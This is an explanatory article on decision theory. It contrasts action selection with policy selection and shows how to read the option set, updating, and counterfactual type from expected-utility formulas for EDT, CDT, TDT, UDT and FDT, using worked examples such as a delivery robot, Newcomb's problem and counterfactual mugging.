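# Action selection and policy selection in decision theory, and how to read the difference from an expected-utility formula

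## What it means to choose an action or a policy

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a machine, should choose when it cannot be sure what will follow from its choice. In most theories, the agent lists its options, gives each a number, and takes the option with the highest number. Philosophers have argued for half a century about how to work out the number. What goes on the list also matters, but it has had less attention. The agent can list actions, which are single things it could do now, or policies, which are whole plans that settle what it would do in every situation it might meet. If it lists policies, it picks the best one and carries out the part that fits the situation it is actually in. The two methods usually lead to the same act, but in some problems they lead to different ones.

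### Expected utility and argmax

The number is nearly always expected utility. A utility U(o) measures how good an outcome o is for the agent, and the expected utility of an action a is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum runs over the outcomes, and P(o | a) is the probability of o given a.

The textbook section *One-Off Decisions* works this through for a delivery robot that can take a short route, on which it may slip and fall down some stairs, or a slower and safer long route. The chance of an accident is 0.2 on the short route and 0.01 on the long one. On a scale from 0 to 100, the short route is worth 100 without an accident and 3 with one; the long route is worth 80 without an accident and 0 with one. So:

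EU(short) = 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 100 = 80.6

EU(long) = 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 80 = 79.2

The short route has the highest expected utility, 80.6. The argmax operator returns the option with the highest value, where max would return the value itself. So argmax over a ∈ A of EU(a) is "short", where A is the set of actions. The set written beneath the argmax is the option set, the list from which the agent picks.

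Adding options can change which one is best. Suppose the textbook robot can also wear pads, which soften a fall but add weight. With pads, the short route has an expected utility of 83 and the long route 74.55, so the short route with pads is the best of the four combinations. Adding the pads as an option doesn't change the probability of an accident or the utility of any original outcome.

### Observations, actions and policies

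The textbook robot observes nothing relevant before it sets off. If we replace its pads with a floor sensor, it gets a reading of "wet" or "dry" before it picks a route. Each reading is an observation, so the set of observations is X = {wet, dry}. The set of actions is A = {short, long}.

An action is an element a of A. A policy is a function π: X→A, which assigns one action to each observation. With two observations and two actions, there are four policies, which make up the set Π. *One-Off Decisions* also uses "policy" for a choice made without an observation, but writers on this subject mean the function.

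To compare them, suppose that the floor is wet one time in four, and that the chance of an accident on the short route is 0.65 when it is wet and 0.05 when it is dry. That keeps the overall chance at 0.2. The short route is then worth 36.95 on a wet floor and 95.15 on a dry one, while the long route is worth 79.2 either way. Weighting the wet case by 0.25 and the dry case by 0.75 gives each policy a value ex ante, that is, from before the sensor has read anything:

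| Policy | π(wet) | π(dry) | Expected utility ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | short | short | 80.60 |
| π₂ | long | long | 79.20 |
| π₃ | long | short | 91.16 |
| π₄ | short | long | 68.64 |

The first two policies ignore the sensor and the last one uses it backwards. The best is π₃.

A policy is a function from observations to actions, so policy selection needs a last step, in which the agent applies the chosen policy to what it has observed. If the sensor reads "wet", the robot computes π₃(wet) and takes the long route. riceissa (2019), in *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)*, states this in terms of types, with π belonging to X→A and π(x) belonging to A. Policy selection and action selection therefore both end in a single action, but they differ in what the agent compares to choose it.

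An agent that selects actions would wait for the reading, see "wet", compare 36.95 with 79.2, and also take the long route.

### Updating on an observation

That second robot did something the first did not: it changed its probabilities when the sensor gave its reading. Before the reading, the probability of an accident on the short route was 0.2. This is a prior probability. After the reading "wet" it was 0.65, a conditional probability, which the agent gets by keeping only the cases that fit the observation and rescaling them:

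P(h | x) = P(h and x) / P(x)

For the short route, "accident and wet" has probability 0.1625 and "wet" has probability 0.25, so the probability of an accident given "wet" is 0.1625/0.25 = 0.65. An agent updates on an observation x by computing expected utility with P(· | x) in place of P. After updating on "wet", the agent excludes the cases in which the sensor reads "dry", while an updateless agent still includes them. The table above is an updateless calculation, since every figure in it averages over both readings.

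An updateless agent still uses evidence, as an example in Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each ball is removed, an artificial agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, aiming for the best average score under a rule that rewards accurate probabilities. After seeing one red ball removed, an ordinary Bayesian updates and says 4/9. Wei Dai's agent never conditions on the draw. It chooses the answer to the history "one red so far" that gives the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out, and that answer is also 4/9. The observation guides what the agent does because it is an input to the decision procedure, but it doesn't change the probabilities with which the agent evaluates its options.

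### Three kinds of counterfactual

The expression P(o | a) is difficult to interpret because an agent that weighs two actions will take only one of them. It has to imagine taking the other, and there is more than one way to do that. Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* illustrates this with a stock pair of sentences. "If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true, since Kennedy was shot. "If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a much bolder claim. The first sentence treats the supposition as information about the actual world, while the second is about what would have happened if one event had been different.

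In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, this difference affects how much money an agent can expect to get. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice, and she put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted one-boxing. Dollars stand in for utility.

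Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent evaluates an action by conditioning on it, as if it had learned that it took that action. If it learns that it one-boxed, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, for an expected $990,000. If it learns that it two-boxed, the box is 99% likely to be empty, for an expected 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So the agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print the first figure as $999,000, but their 99% probability gives $990,000.) *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) points out a technical gap in this method: conditional probabilities are undefined when the condition has probability zero, so an agent certain that it will one-box cannot assign any value to two-boxing.

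A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) supposes an action by intervening on it. The agent changes the act in its model of the world, updates whatever the act causes, and holds everything else fixed, including the contents of the box. If p is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more for any p. The agent therefore takes both boxes, and because the predictor could anticipate this, the agent usually leaves with $1,000.

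Functional decision theory (FDT) relies on a logical counterfactual. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe agents who ask which output of their decision function would lead to the best outcome, whereas a CDT agent asks which physical act would. On this view, the predictor must have worked through something very like the agent's reasoning to predict its choice. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two to calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, though neither causes the other's result. So an agent that supposes its function outputs "one-box" also supposes a matching prediction. The expected values are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so the agent takes one box.

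EDT and FDT give the same dollar values here, so distinguishing them requires another case. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that an arterial lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. Agents following the simple version of EDT abstain, because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke. The lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so a different output from the decision function would not change it.

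None of this settles whether to take one box or two. Defenders of CDT answer that the predictor rewards irrational people. The critical essay *On Functional Decision Theory* describes the same disagreement for a variant with two transparent boxes, where taking both guarantees an extra $1,000, yet nearly all one-boxers end up with $1 million. The logical counterfactual is the least developed of the three. If an agent's function in fact outputs "one-box", then "it outputs two-box" is false in the same way as a wrong sum, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfying general account of how to reason from such a supposition.

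The standard Newcomb problem does not show the difference between choosing an action and choosing a policy, because the agent sees the same closed box whatever the predictor has done. With only one possible observation, a policy specifies only one action, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action.

### Where the distinction became explicit

Soares and Fallenstein credit the philosopher David Gauthier with advocating the choice of whole policies in 1994. Wei Dai later expressed the idea in formulas in two posts on the forum LessWrong. The first, from August 2009, described what is now called UDT1, the first version of updateless decision theory. On receiving an input, a UDT1 agent considers each possible output for *that* input and returns the best. Wei Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input separately would produce the best overall mapping from inputs to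 outputs. In February 2010, Wei Dai published an apparent counterexample, in which copies of one agent fail to coordinate, and a corrected version, UDT1.1, which ranks the mappings themselves. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out the two versions side by side. A UDT1.1 agent ranks all the mappings before any input arrives, then only has to look up its answer.

Soares and Fallenstein then used the name "policy selection" for this. The main equation for FDT in the 2017 paper ranges over actions, although a draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents FDT as a generalisation of Wei Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory (TDT). A footnote in the 2017 paper explains that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that ranges over policies, and that the difference matters in certain problems with several agents but in none that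 they discuss there.

### Two questions to keep apart

These theories differ in what the agent ranks and, separately, in whether it conditions its probabilities on the observation before ranking. The literature often conflates these differences. Soares and Fallenstein call policy-selecting theories "updateless" because the agent picks its policy before it updates. That is a reasonable description of those theories, but not every updateless agent selects policies. UDT1's agent, for example, ranks single actions and does not update. The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* accordingly gets from EDT to UDT1.1 in two steps. It first stops conditioning the probabilities on the observation, then replaces actions with policies.

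The robot example illustrates the halfway position, ranking actions without updating. When the sensor reads "wet", an updating robot compares the two routes on a wet floor and finds the long one better by 42.25. A robot that ranks actions without updating instead compares the average value, over wet and dry floors, of taking each route when the sensor reads "wet". If it would take the short route on a dry floor, the averages are 80.60 for the short route and 91.16 for the long one; if it would take the long route there, they are 68.64 and 79.20. In both cases the long route is better by about 10.56, which is 42.25 multiplied by the one-in-four chance of a wet floor. This robot keeps its prior but compares only two actions, whereas a robot selecting policies would compare four policies.

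## How to read the option set from the formula

The robot that ranked two routes without updating took the same route as the robot that ranked four policies. Nobody could tell from their behaviour which method each one used, but their formulas would show it. The formulas of the main theories have roughly the same shape, which riceissa writes out with slots to fill in:

argmax over *options* of Σₒ P(o | *observation*, *supposition*) × U(o)

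The options are actions, policies or programs. The observation is what the agent has seen, and in some theories this slot is empty. The supposition is that the agent takes the option being evaluated, and theories differ in how they represent this.

Philosophers have argued mostly about the supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares quote James Joyce, whose theorem on expected utility covers both CDT and EDT, as saying that decision theories disagree about "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated". Joyce is talking about the probabilities, and he takes for granted that the things to evaluate are actions. A reader should check that assumption first.

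### The four steps

1. Find the variable under the argmax and ask what type of thing it is: an action a in A, a policy π in Π, or a program.
2. Look behind the conditioning bar for OBS = x, which marks updating.
3. See how the option enters the probability: as ACT = a, as do(ACT = a), or as "the decision procedure outputs a" (or π).
4. Compare the types of the two sides. The agent has to end up with an action, so a formula that picks a policy must still apply it to x.

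The variable usually appears beneath the argmax, or after the word "over" if the formula is written on a single line. The reader can't tell much from the letter alone, since Wei Dai writes Y for a single output and other authors write f for a policy. The set it comes from matters more. If the members of that set are functions from observations to actions, the agent selects policies. The number of options also helps distinguish the two cases. An agent with three actions and five possible observations compares three expected utilities if it selects actions, and 3⁵ = 243 if it selects policies.

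OBS is the variable for what the agent observes. If OBS = x appears after the conditioning bar, the agent has dropped every case in which it would have seen something else. A formula without OBS = x usually belongs to an updateless theory, but there are two exceptions. First, Yudkowsky and Soares leave x out when the agent observes nothing during the problem, so their EDT formula for Newcomb's problem has no OBS = x, although EDT updates. Second, an author can condition the probabilities beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an EDT agent's model of the world as P(· | x), and an author who gave that model its own name could leave x out of the rest of the formula. The absence of OBS = x is therefore a sign of an updateless theory only if P is the prior and the agent had something to observe.

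ACT is the variable for what the agent physically does. Whether the agent conditions on ACT or intervenes on it can matter even without a predictor, as Yudkowsky and Soares show with a choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If we learn that a rational agent picked up the $1 bill, she probably had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. If we suppose that she had picked it up with everything else as it was, she is $99 poorer. P(o | ACT = a) therefore reflects a higher probability that the strange man is there, while P(o | do(ACT = a)) leaves that probability unchanged.

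A logical counterfactual has the name of the decision procedure in the position where evidential and causal ones have ACT. riceissa found four notations for it. Two are do(DT(…) = …) and true(DT(…) = …), where DT stands for the theory's own name. The other two put the supposition in corner quotes, followed by a boxed arrow (□→) or a triangle (▹).

### EDT, CDT and TDT

In this notation, the two standard theories are:

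EDT(P, x) = argmax over a ∈ A of Σₒ P(o | OBS = x, ACT = a) × U(o)

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a ∈ A of Σₒ P(o | OBS = x, do(ACT = a)) × U(o)

The G in the CDT formula is a graph of which variables cause which, and the agent needs it to know what an intervention would change. Yudkowsky and Soares abbreviate the sum as an expectation, E(V | …), where V is the utility of the outcome, but the formula still has the same parts. EDT and CDT both rank actions and both update. They differ only in that EDT uses ACT = a where CDT uses do(ACT = a), so fifty years of argument between their defenders have not changed the option set.

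EDT cannot evaluate an action that the agent gives probability zero, so Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent ignore any such action, which shrinks the option set. The argmax in the formula runs over all of A, but an agent certain that it will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem has only that action left to rank, so it takes both.

TDT keeps the actions and the updating and changes what the agent supposes. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, represents the decision-maker as a computational process, whose output may be correlated with the outputs of other processes. Daniel Hintze put the theory into a formula in the 2014 paper *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas*. With x in place of Hintze's s, for "sense data", it is:

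TDT(x) = argmax over a ∈ A of Σₒ P(TDT(x) = a □→ o | OBS = x) × U(o)

The boxed arrow means "if this were so, that would follow". A 2009 forum post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, explains such a counterfactual as surgery on a causal graph, in which the agent sets one node to a value and works out what follows, given the other things it knows. The supposition has moved in front of the bar, which can make the formula look unlike the CDT one, but OBS = x is still behind the bar, so TDT updates on the observation.

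### UDT1 and UDT1.1

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* is harder to read this way, because its formula has no outcomes o and no OBS. The agent is a program S. It receives an input X, made up of all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y. The world is also a program, one that runs S somewhere inside it, and the agent may be unsure which program the world is. Its utility function therefore applies to execution histories, which are complete records of what each candidate program does when it runs. McAllister writes E for a list of these histories, one for each program, and gives the rule as:

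argmax over outputs Y of Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

M is what Wei Dai calls "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that assigns probabilities to mathematical facts the agent cannot work out for certain. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would have the histories E if the algorithm were to return Y upon receiving X. (McAllister's X is a single input, which Yudkowsky and Soares would write as x.)

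The variable under the argmax is a single output, so UDT1 selects actions. The X inside M identifies which output the agent is setting, as in "on input X, the algorithm returns Y". The agent has not conditioned on X, although the notation can suggest that it has. An agent that had updated on X would assign probability zero to histories in which nobody runs it on X, while a UDT1 agent leaves their probabilities unchanged. For example, when the robot evaluates "take the long route on reading 'wet'", the dry floor still has its probability of 0.75. Wei Dai adds that the agent can safely ignore programs that its output cannot affect, so it need not set their probabilities to zero and rescale the rest.

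Wei Dai's first example, a problem known as counterfactual mugging, shows how much can depend on this. The agent has $100, and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, the agent faces a request for the $100. On tails, it faces no request, but it receives $10,000 if a predictor called Omega predicts that it would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. If Omega's predictions are always right and dollars stand in for utility, a UDT1 agent computes:

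pay: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050

refuse: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

An agent that ranks actions with its prior probabilities pays, because paying has an expected value of $5,050. If we put OBS = heads after the conditioning bar, the tails terms disappear, so paying is worth $0 and refusing is worth $100. A TDT agent therefore refuses, as riceissa notes. Both agents rank the same two actions. The first agent gets the $5,050 without ranking policies, although people sometimes use counterfactual mugging to argue for choosing policies. The agent makes no choice on tails, so ranking policies would give it the same two expected values.

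For UDT1.1, McAllister has:

argmax over mappings f ∈ I of Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

The variable is now a function from inputs to outputs, so UDT1.1 selects policies. X no longer appears in M because the supposition "the algorithm implements f" already covers every input. After finding the best f, the agent returns f(X).

McAllister's I is the set of mappings that the agent's algorithm might be implementing, as far as the agent knows. This set could be smaller than Π. If the robot can already prove that it will never take the short route on a wet floor, two of its four policies drop out of I. Soares and Fallenstein, by contrast, count any function from observations to actions as a policy. The set A in the EDT formula can similarly be read as including or excluding the actions that the agent is sure it won't take.

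### The two versions of FDT

The main formula in the FDT paper, by Yudkowsky and Soares, is:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a ∈ A of Σₒ P(o | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) × U(o)

The option is an action and the counterfactual is logical. An x appears behind the bar, but the formula does not condition on OBS = x. Yudkowsky and Soares underline that x, along with the P and G beside it, to show that it is part of a variable's name. If x is 3, for example, then Z followed by an underlined x is the variable Z3. A robot that reads "wet" intervenes on the variable for "what FDT outputs on 'wet'", and a robot that reads "dry" intervenes on a different variable. A CDT agent would intervene on ACT in both cases and condition on a different observation in each. FDT is updateless because its agents respond to what they see without conditioning on it.

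The name FDT also appears on both sides, which makes the definition look circular. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent can have a variable for the output of its own procedure without knowing the variable's value, much as one can write "the sum of these numbers" before adding them up. They cite a theorem by Stephen Kleene that guarantees programs can contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

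Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred to write true(FDT(P, x) = a) in their formula for functional decision theory, where the true operator adjusts the probability distribution P to a world in which the sentence is true. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of that operator, so they use do instead and assume that the graph G shows logical dependence as well as causes.

Their version over policies gets only a footnote, without a formula. riceissa supplied one:

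(FDT(P, x))(x) = (argmax over π ∈ Π of Σₒ P(o | true(FDT(P, x) = π)) × U(o))(x)

The large bracket on the right selects a policy, and the final (x) applies that policy to the observation. Nothing in the bracket conditions on OBS, so this version is updateless too.

### The classification, and what it leaves out

With the formulas in place, riceissa's classification follows quickly:

| Theory | Option set | Updates on x? | Counterfactual |
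|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | actions | yes | evidential |
| CDT | actions | yes | causal |
| TDT | actions | yes | logical |
| UDT1 | actions | no | logical |
| FDT, over actions | actions | no | logical |
| UDT1.1 | policies | no | logical |
| FDT, over policies | policies | no | logical |
| UDT2 | programs | no | logical |
| LDT | unspecified | unspecified | logical |

LDT, or logical decision theory, is an umbrella term for all the theories with logical counterfactuals. The row for UDT2, a later proposal by Wei Dai, is partly a guess because riceissa had only forum comments as a source. riceissa also believes that UDT1 and FDT over actions always give the same decisions, and invites readers to supply a counterexample.

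For each pair of theories, a second table in the post lists a problem on which they disagree. It treats UDT1 and FDT over actions as one theory, and UDT1.1 and FDT over policies as another, which leaves five theories and ten pairs. Newcomb's problem separates CDT from the other four. Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if she predicts that he will pay her afterwards, separates EDT from the theories with logical counterfactuals. Counterfactual mugging separates TDT from the updateless theories. None of these nine disagreements comes from ranking policies, so someone could easily learn most of this literature without noticing the option set. The tenth pair, UDT1 and UDT1.1, differs only in the option set. To separate them, riceissa uses Wei Dai's problem of copies that have to coordinate.

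In the table, every theory that ranks policies is updateless and has logical counterfactuals. That reflects which theories people have named, and the formulas themselves allow other combinations. Soares and Fallenstein describe a variant of CDT that ranks policies:

(argmax over π ∈ Π of Σₒ P(o | do(POLICY = π)) × U(o))(x)

Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* proposes a policy-based causal theory for artificial agents. Soares and Fallenstein test their own policy-based variant of CDT on blackmail. A researcher who can predict an agent from its source code will release a damaging virus only if she is sure that the agent will pay her to stop it. Once the virus is out, an ordinary CDT agent pays, because paying costs less than the damage. The variant refuses, because a policy of refusing would have stopped her from releasing the virus.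 But if she predicts from an old copy of the source code, made before the agent could change itself, the variant pays, because nothing the agent does now can cause that copy to behave differently. Soares and Fallenstein consider this a failure even though the agent ranks policies, and they think the remedy is to change the counterfactual.

Others have described UDT as EDT with a different option set, a view *coherent care* attributes to Daniel Herrmann. On this view, EDT and CDT select the best action, while UDT selects the best policy by EDT's standard. The formulas partly support this, since replacing actions with policies is one of the two steps from EDT to UDT1.1. The other step, deleting OBS = x, can make a difference by itself, as UDT1 shows.

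The comparison with EDT also exposes a weak point in the classification. Its last column treats "logical" as a third alternative to "evidential" and "causal", but a commenter on riceissa's post suggests two separate questions. One is whether the agent supposes a physical act or an output of its decision procedure. The other is whether it conditions on that supposition or intervenes on it. That gives four combinations:

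| | Condition | Intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Physical act | EDT | CDT |
| Output of the procedure | UDT1, UDT1.1 | TDT, FDT |

In the same thread, Wei Dai confirms this placement of UDT, describing it as conditioning on a probability distribution that covers logical facts. Dai finds this simpler and knows of no compelling argument for the causal graphs in FDT. This was one reason Dai did not become a co-author of the FDT paper, since readers would have taken that as a change of mind. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT in a footnote but point out that nobody has defined probabilities conditional on a false logical statement. None of this affects the option set, because an author can put a or π into any of the four cells.

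### When the notation goes wrong

The fourth step, comparing types, is useful because published formulas do contain mismatches. Hintze's formula for UDT1.1, with the outcomes written as o, is:

UDT(s) = argmax over f of Σₒ P(UDT := f: s ↦ a □→ o) × U(o)

For Hintze, a decision procedure takes in sense data and outputs an action, so UDT(s) on the left should be an action. But the argmax on the right returns the best function f from sense data to actions, and an action cannot equal a function. Someone who looked only at the left side would classify the theory as action selection, when the options under the argmax show that it is policy selection. The "s ↦ a" adds to the confusion because it looks as if the agent has used its actual observation s, but it only indicates that f maps sense data to actions.

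Gurkenglas pointed out the mismatch in a comment on riceissa's post, years after it appeared. riceissa considered two repairs, depending on whether the agent needs to know s before it can choose a policy. If it does, UDT(s) is the policy and UDT(s)(s) is the action. If it doesn't, UDT is the policy and UDT(s) is the action. riceissa's best guess was that the agent doesn't need s. McAllister's version of UDT1.1 fits that guess, since its agent calculates the best mapping without any input.

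The same doubt applies to riceissa's own (FDT(P, x))(x), where x appears twice. In reply to Gurkenglas, riceissa suggested FDT(P)(x) instead, with true(FDT(P) = π) as the supposition:

FDT(P)(x) = (argmax over π ∈ Π of Σₒ P(o | true(FDT(P) = π)) × U(o))(x)

Dropping x from the variable's name can affect the answer. In the older formula, x is part of the name, as it is in FDT over actions. If one copy of the robot reads "wet" and another reads "dry", the "wet" copy's supposition that FDT(P, wet) is π₃ doesn't by itself determine FDT(P, dry), the variable that governs the other copy. Unless something else in the model links the two variables, the part of π₃ that deals with dry floors has no effect. FDT(P) is a single variable for all observations, so supposing that it equals π₃ settles what both copies do, which is presumably what anyone who ranks policies wants.

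The position of the conditioning bar can also matter. riceissa rewrites Hintze's TDT formula in the style of the FDT paper, so that the probability becomes P(o | OBS = x, true(TDT(P, x) = a)). This puts the observation and the supposition side by side, so the formula no longer shows which the agent deals with first. In Parfit's hitchhiker, that order decides whether an agent who has just arrived in the city pays the driver. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver's predictions are right 99% of the time, the fare is $1,000, and staying in the desert costs the equivalent of $1,000,000.

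Suppose the agent first imagines an output and then keeps only the cases in which it is in the city. Paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs nothing, so it refuses. Now suppose it first updates on being in the city, which is evidence about whether the driver predicted correctly, and only then imagines an output and works out what the driver would have done. If it initially gave paying and refusing equal probability, the driver is still 99% likely to have been right. Paying then has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, and refusing has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, so it pays.

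riceissa's table has TDT paying, which fits Hintze's boxed arrow and the second calculation. In the usual notation for causal graphs, though, P(o | OBS = x, do(…)) stands for the first calculation, in which the intervention comes before the conditioning. CDT avoids the problem because an observation made before the act is not one of its effects, and the order then makes no difference. With a logical counterfactual, the observation may itself depend on the output that the agent is imagining, so the notation has to make the order clear.

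### When there is only one possible observation

In problems like Newcomb's, where the agent can make only one observation, choosing a policy amounts to choosing an action. Updating on OBS = x also changes nothing, because it already has probability 1. The theories can then differ only in the counterfactual they use, so such a problem can distinguish CDT from FDT but not UDT1 from UDT1.1.

The same thing happens in code. In another comment on riceissa's post, Alex Flint describes implementing CDT, EDT and some form of FDT in about 45 lines of Python, and asks how to add UDT1 or UDT1.1. The program did not yet include observations, so it could not represent the difference between UDT1 and UDT1.1, and there was no way to tell from it which version of FDT Flint had written. To handle problems with several observations, or with a sequence of choices like those for which Everitt, Leike and Hutter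 give formulas, a program needs a type for policies as well as one for actions.

### Three formulas to classify

In these formulas, s is a sensor reading from a set S, y is a movement from a set Y, h is an outcome, Q is a prior probability and W is utility. D is the agent's decision procedure. The variable READING is what the sensor shows, and the variable RULE is the physical setting that determines how the machine responds to each reading.

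Formula A: argmax over y ∈ Y of Σₕ Q(h | D(s) = y) × W(h)

Formula B: (argmax over g: S → Y of Σₕ Q(h | do(RULE = g)) × W(h))(s)

Formula C: (argmax over g: S → Y of Σₕ Q(h | READING = s, D = g) × W(h))(s)

Formula A selects actions, because y is a single movement. It is updateless because it does not condition on READING = s; the s after the bar only identifies which output the agent is supposing. The agent conditions on this supposition about the procedure's output. Formula A is therefore UDT1, or the evidential version of FDT over actions.

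Formula B selects policies, because g is a function from readings to movements. The (s) at the end applies the chosen policy to the reading s, which gives a movement. The formula doesn't condition on READING = s, so it is updateless. The agent intervenes on a physical setting, so the counterfactual is causal. This is the variant of CDT that Soares and Fallenstein describe.

Formula C also selects policies, but READING = s comes after the conditioning bar, so the agent updates first. It uses a logical counterfactual, computed by conditioning. No theory in riceissa's table has this combination, but we can still calculate what it would do with the robot's figures. After a reading of "wet", π₂ and π₃ both score 79.2, and π₁ and π₄ both score 36.95. The agent takes the long route, but it has no reason to prefer π₃ to π₂ because it has already ruled out the dry floors on which those two policies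 differ.

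## When the two methods agree, and what breaks the agreement

All versions of the robot take the long route on a wet floor, and their agreement doesn't depend on the particular numbers in the example. In most decision problems, the best policy consists of the best action for each observation, which can be proved in a few lines. Choosing a policy in advance can lead to a different action only when some step of that proof fails.

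### The ordinary case

Suppose the agent makes one observation and then acts. To find the ex ante expected utility of a policy, we average over the observations the agent might make and over the outcomes that might follow each one:

EU(π) = Σₓ P(x | π) × Σₒ P(o | x, π) × U(o)

Now add two assumptions. The policy has no influence on what the agent observes, so P(x | π) is just P(x). And once the agent has observed x, the outcome depends on the action π(x) and on nothing else in the policy, so P(o | x, π) is P(o | x, π(x)). If E[U | x, a] stands for the expected utility of action a after observation x, the formula becomes:

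EU(π) = Σₓ P(x) × E[U | x, π(x)]

There is one term for each observation, and it contains only the action that the policy assigns to that observation. If the robot changes what it would do on "wet", the "wet" term changes and the "dry" term stays the same. The agent can therefore make the whole sum as large as possible by making each term as large as possible. P(x) multiplies the value of every action by the same number, so it can't change which action comes out best. This gives:

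max over π ∈ Π of EU(π) = Σₓ P(x) × max over a ∈ A of E[U | x, a]

On the left, an agent ranks whole policies with its prior. On the right, it waits for the observation, updates and picks an action.

Poole and Mackworth's *Sequential Decisions*, from the same textbook as the delivery robot, has an example small enough to check in full. An agent hears a weather forecast and decides whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.3. Before a rainy day the forecast is sunny with probability 0.15, cloudy with 0.25 and rainy with 0.6; before a dry day the figures are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Leaving the umbrella at home is worth 100 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Taking it is worth 20 if it stays dry and 70 if it rains. An agent that updates on the forecast gets these values:

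| Forecast | Probability | Chance of rain | Take it | Leave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.535 | 0.08 | 24.2 | 91.6 |
| cloudy | 0.215 | 0.35 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| rainy | 0.250 | 0.72 | 56.0 | 28.0 |

It takes the umbrella only when the forecast is rainy. With three forecasts and two actions there are 2³ = 8 policies, and ranking all of them ex ante picks out the same behaviour:

| Sunny | Cloudy | Rainy | Expected utility ex ante |
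|---|---|---|---|
| leave | leave | take | 77.00 |
| leave | take | take | 71.05 |
| leave | leave | leave | 70.00 |
| leave | take | leave | 64.05 |
| take | leave | take | 40.95 |
| take | take | take | 35.00 |
| take | leave | leave | 33.95 |
| take | take | leave | 28.00 |

The 77 is the sum of 49 for a sunny forecast, 14 for cloudy and 14 for rainy. Poole and Mackworth's algorithm works with these terms directly. For a rainy forecast, it compares 14 with 7, while an updating agent compares 56 with 28. The algorithm never divides by the probability of the forecast, because dividing both numbers by it wouldn't change which is larger.

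The shortcut saves a lot of work in larger problems. In another of the textbook's examples, an agent that may have heard a report of people leaving a building decides whether to check for smoke and then whether to call the fire department. There are 4 possible rules for the first decision and 2⁸ = 256 for the second, which makes 1,024 policies. An agent that takes each situation separately makes only ten choices between two actions.

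### Normal form and extensive form

Statisticians have known this result for decades as the equivalence of normal and extensive forms. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, describe these as two ways of solving a decision problem. In the normal form, the agent specifies in advance what it will do in every eventuality, while in the extensive form it chooses each action only when it reaches that decision point. Huntley and Troffaes credit Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer with showing that the two forms are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected utility.

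The usual way to solve the extensive form is backward induction, which starts from the last decision and works towards the first. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) illustrates it with a walker in the Lake District who can take a waterproof or not, and can first buy a newspaper with a forecast. The walk is worth 10 in rain and 15 in dry weather with the waterproof, and 5 and 20 without it. The probability of rain is 0.5, rising to 0.7 if the newspaper forecasts rain and falling to 0.2 if it doesn't. The newspaper forecasts rain with probability 0.6.

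Starting at the end, the walker finds that taking the waterproof is better after a forecast of rain (11.5 against 9.5) and going without is better otherwise (17 against 14). The paper is therefore worth 0.6 × 11.5 + 0.4 × 17 = 13.7, less its price. Without the paper, both options are worth 12.5, so the walker should buy it if it costs less than 1.2. Ranking all six complete plans gives the same answer. A free forecast can never hurt, because a walker who has one can choose a plan that ignores it.

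The equivalence holds only under certain conditions. If an observation has probability zero, its term is zero whatever the policy says, so an ex ante ranking leaves the action there undecided. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, also explicitly require that, for any two available policies, any policy that follows the first on some observations and the second on the rest is available too. If the robot's memory could hold only "always short" and "always long", for example, its best policy would be worth 80.60, although choosing the best route for each reading is worth 91.16.

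The agent also needs a single prior. Some statisticians find it hard to justify one, so they use a set of priors and judge each option by its worst expected result over the set. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, shows how this can break the equivalence. Suppose an official is considering a new programme whose effect in a study population is −2 or +2 with equal probability, and whose effect on the official's own population is within 1 of that. The official is sure only that the effect on their own population averages zero, so its expected value is −t if the study effect is −2 and +t if the study effect is +2, for some t between 1 and 3.

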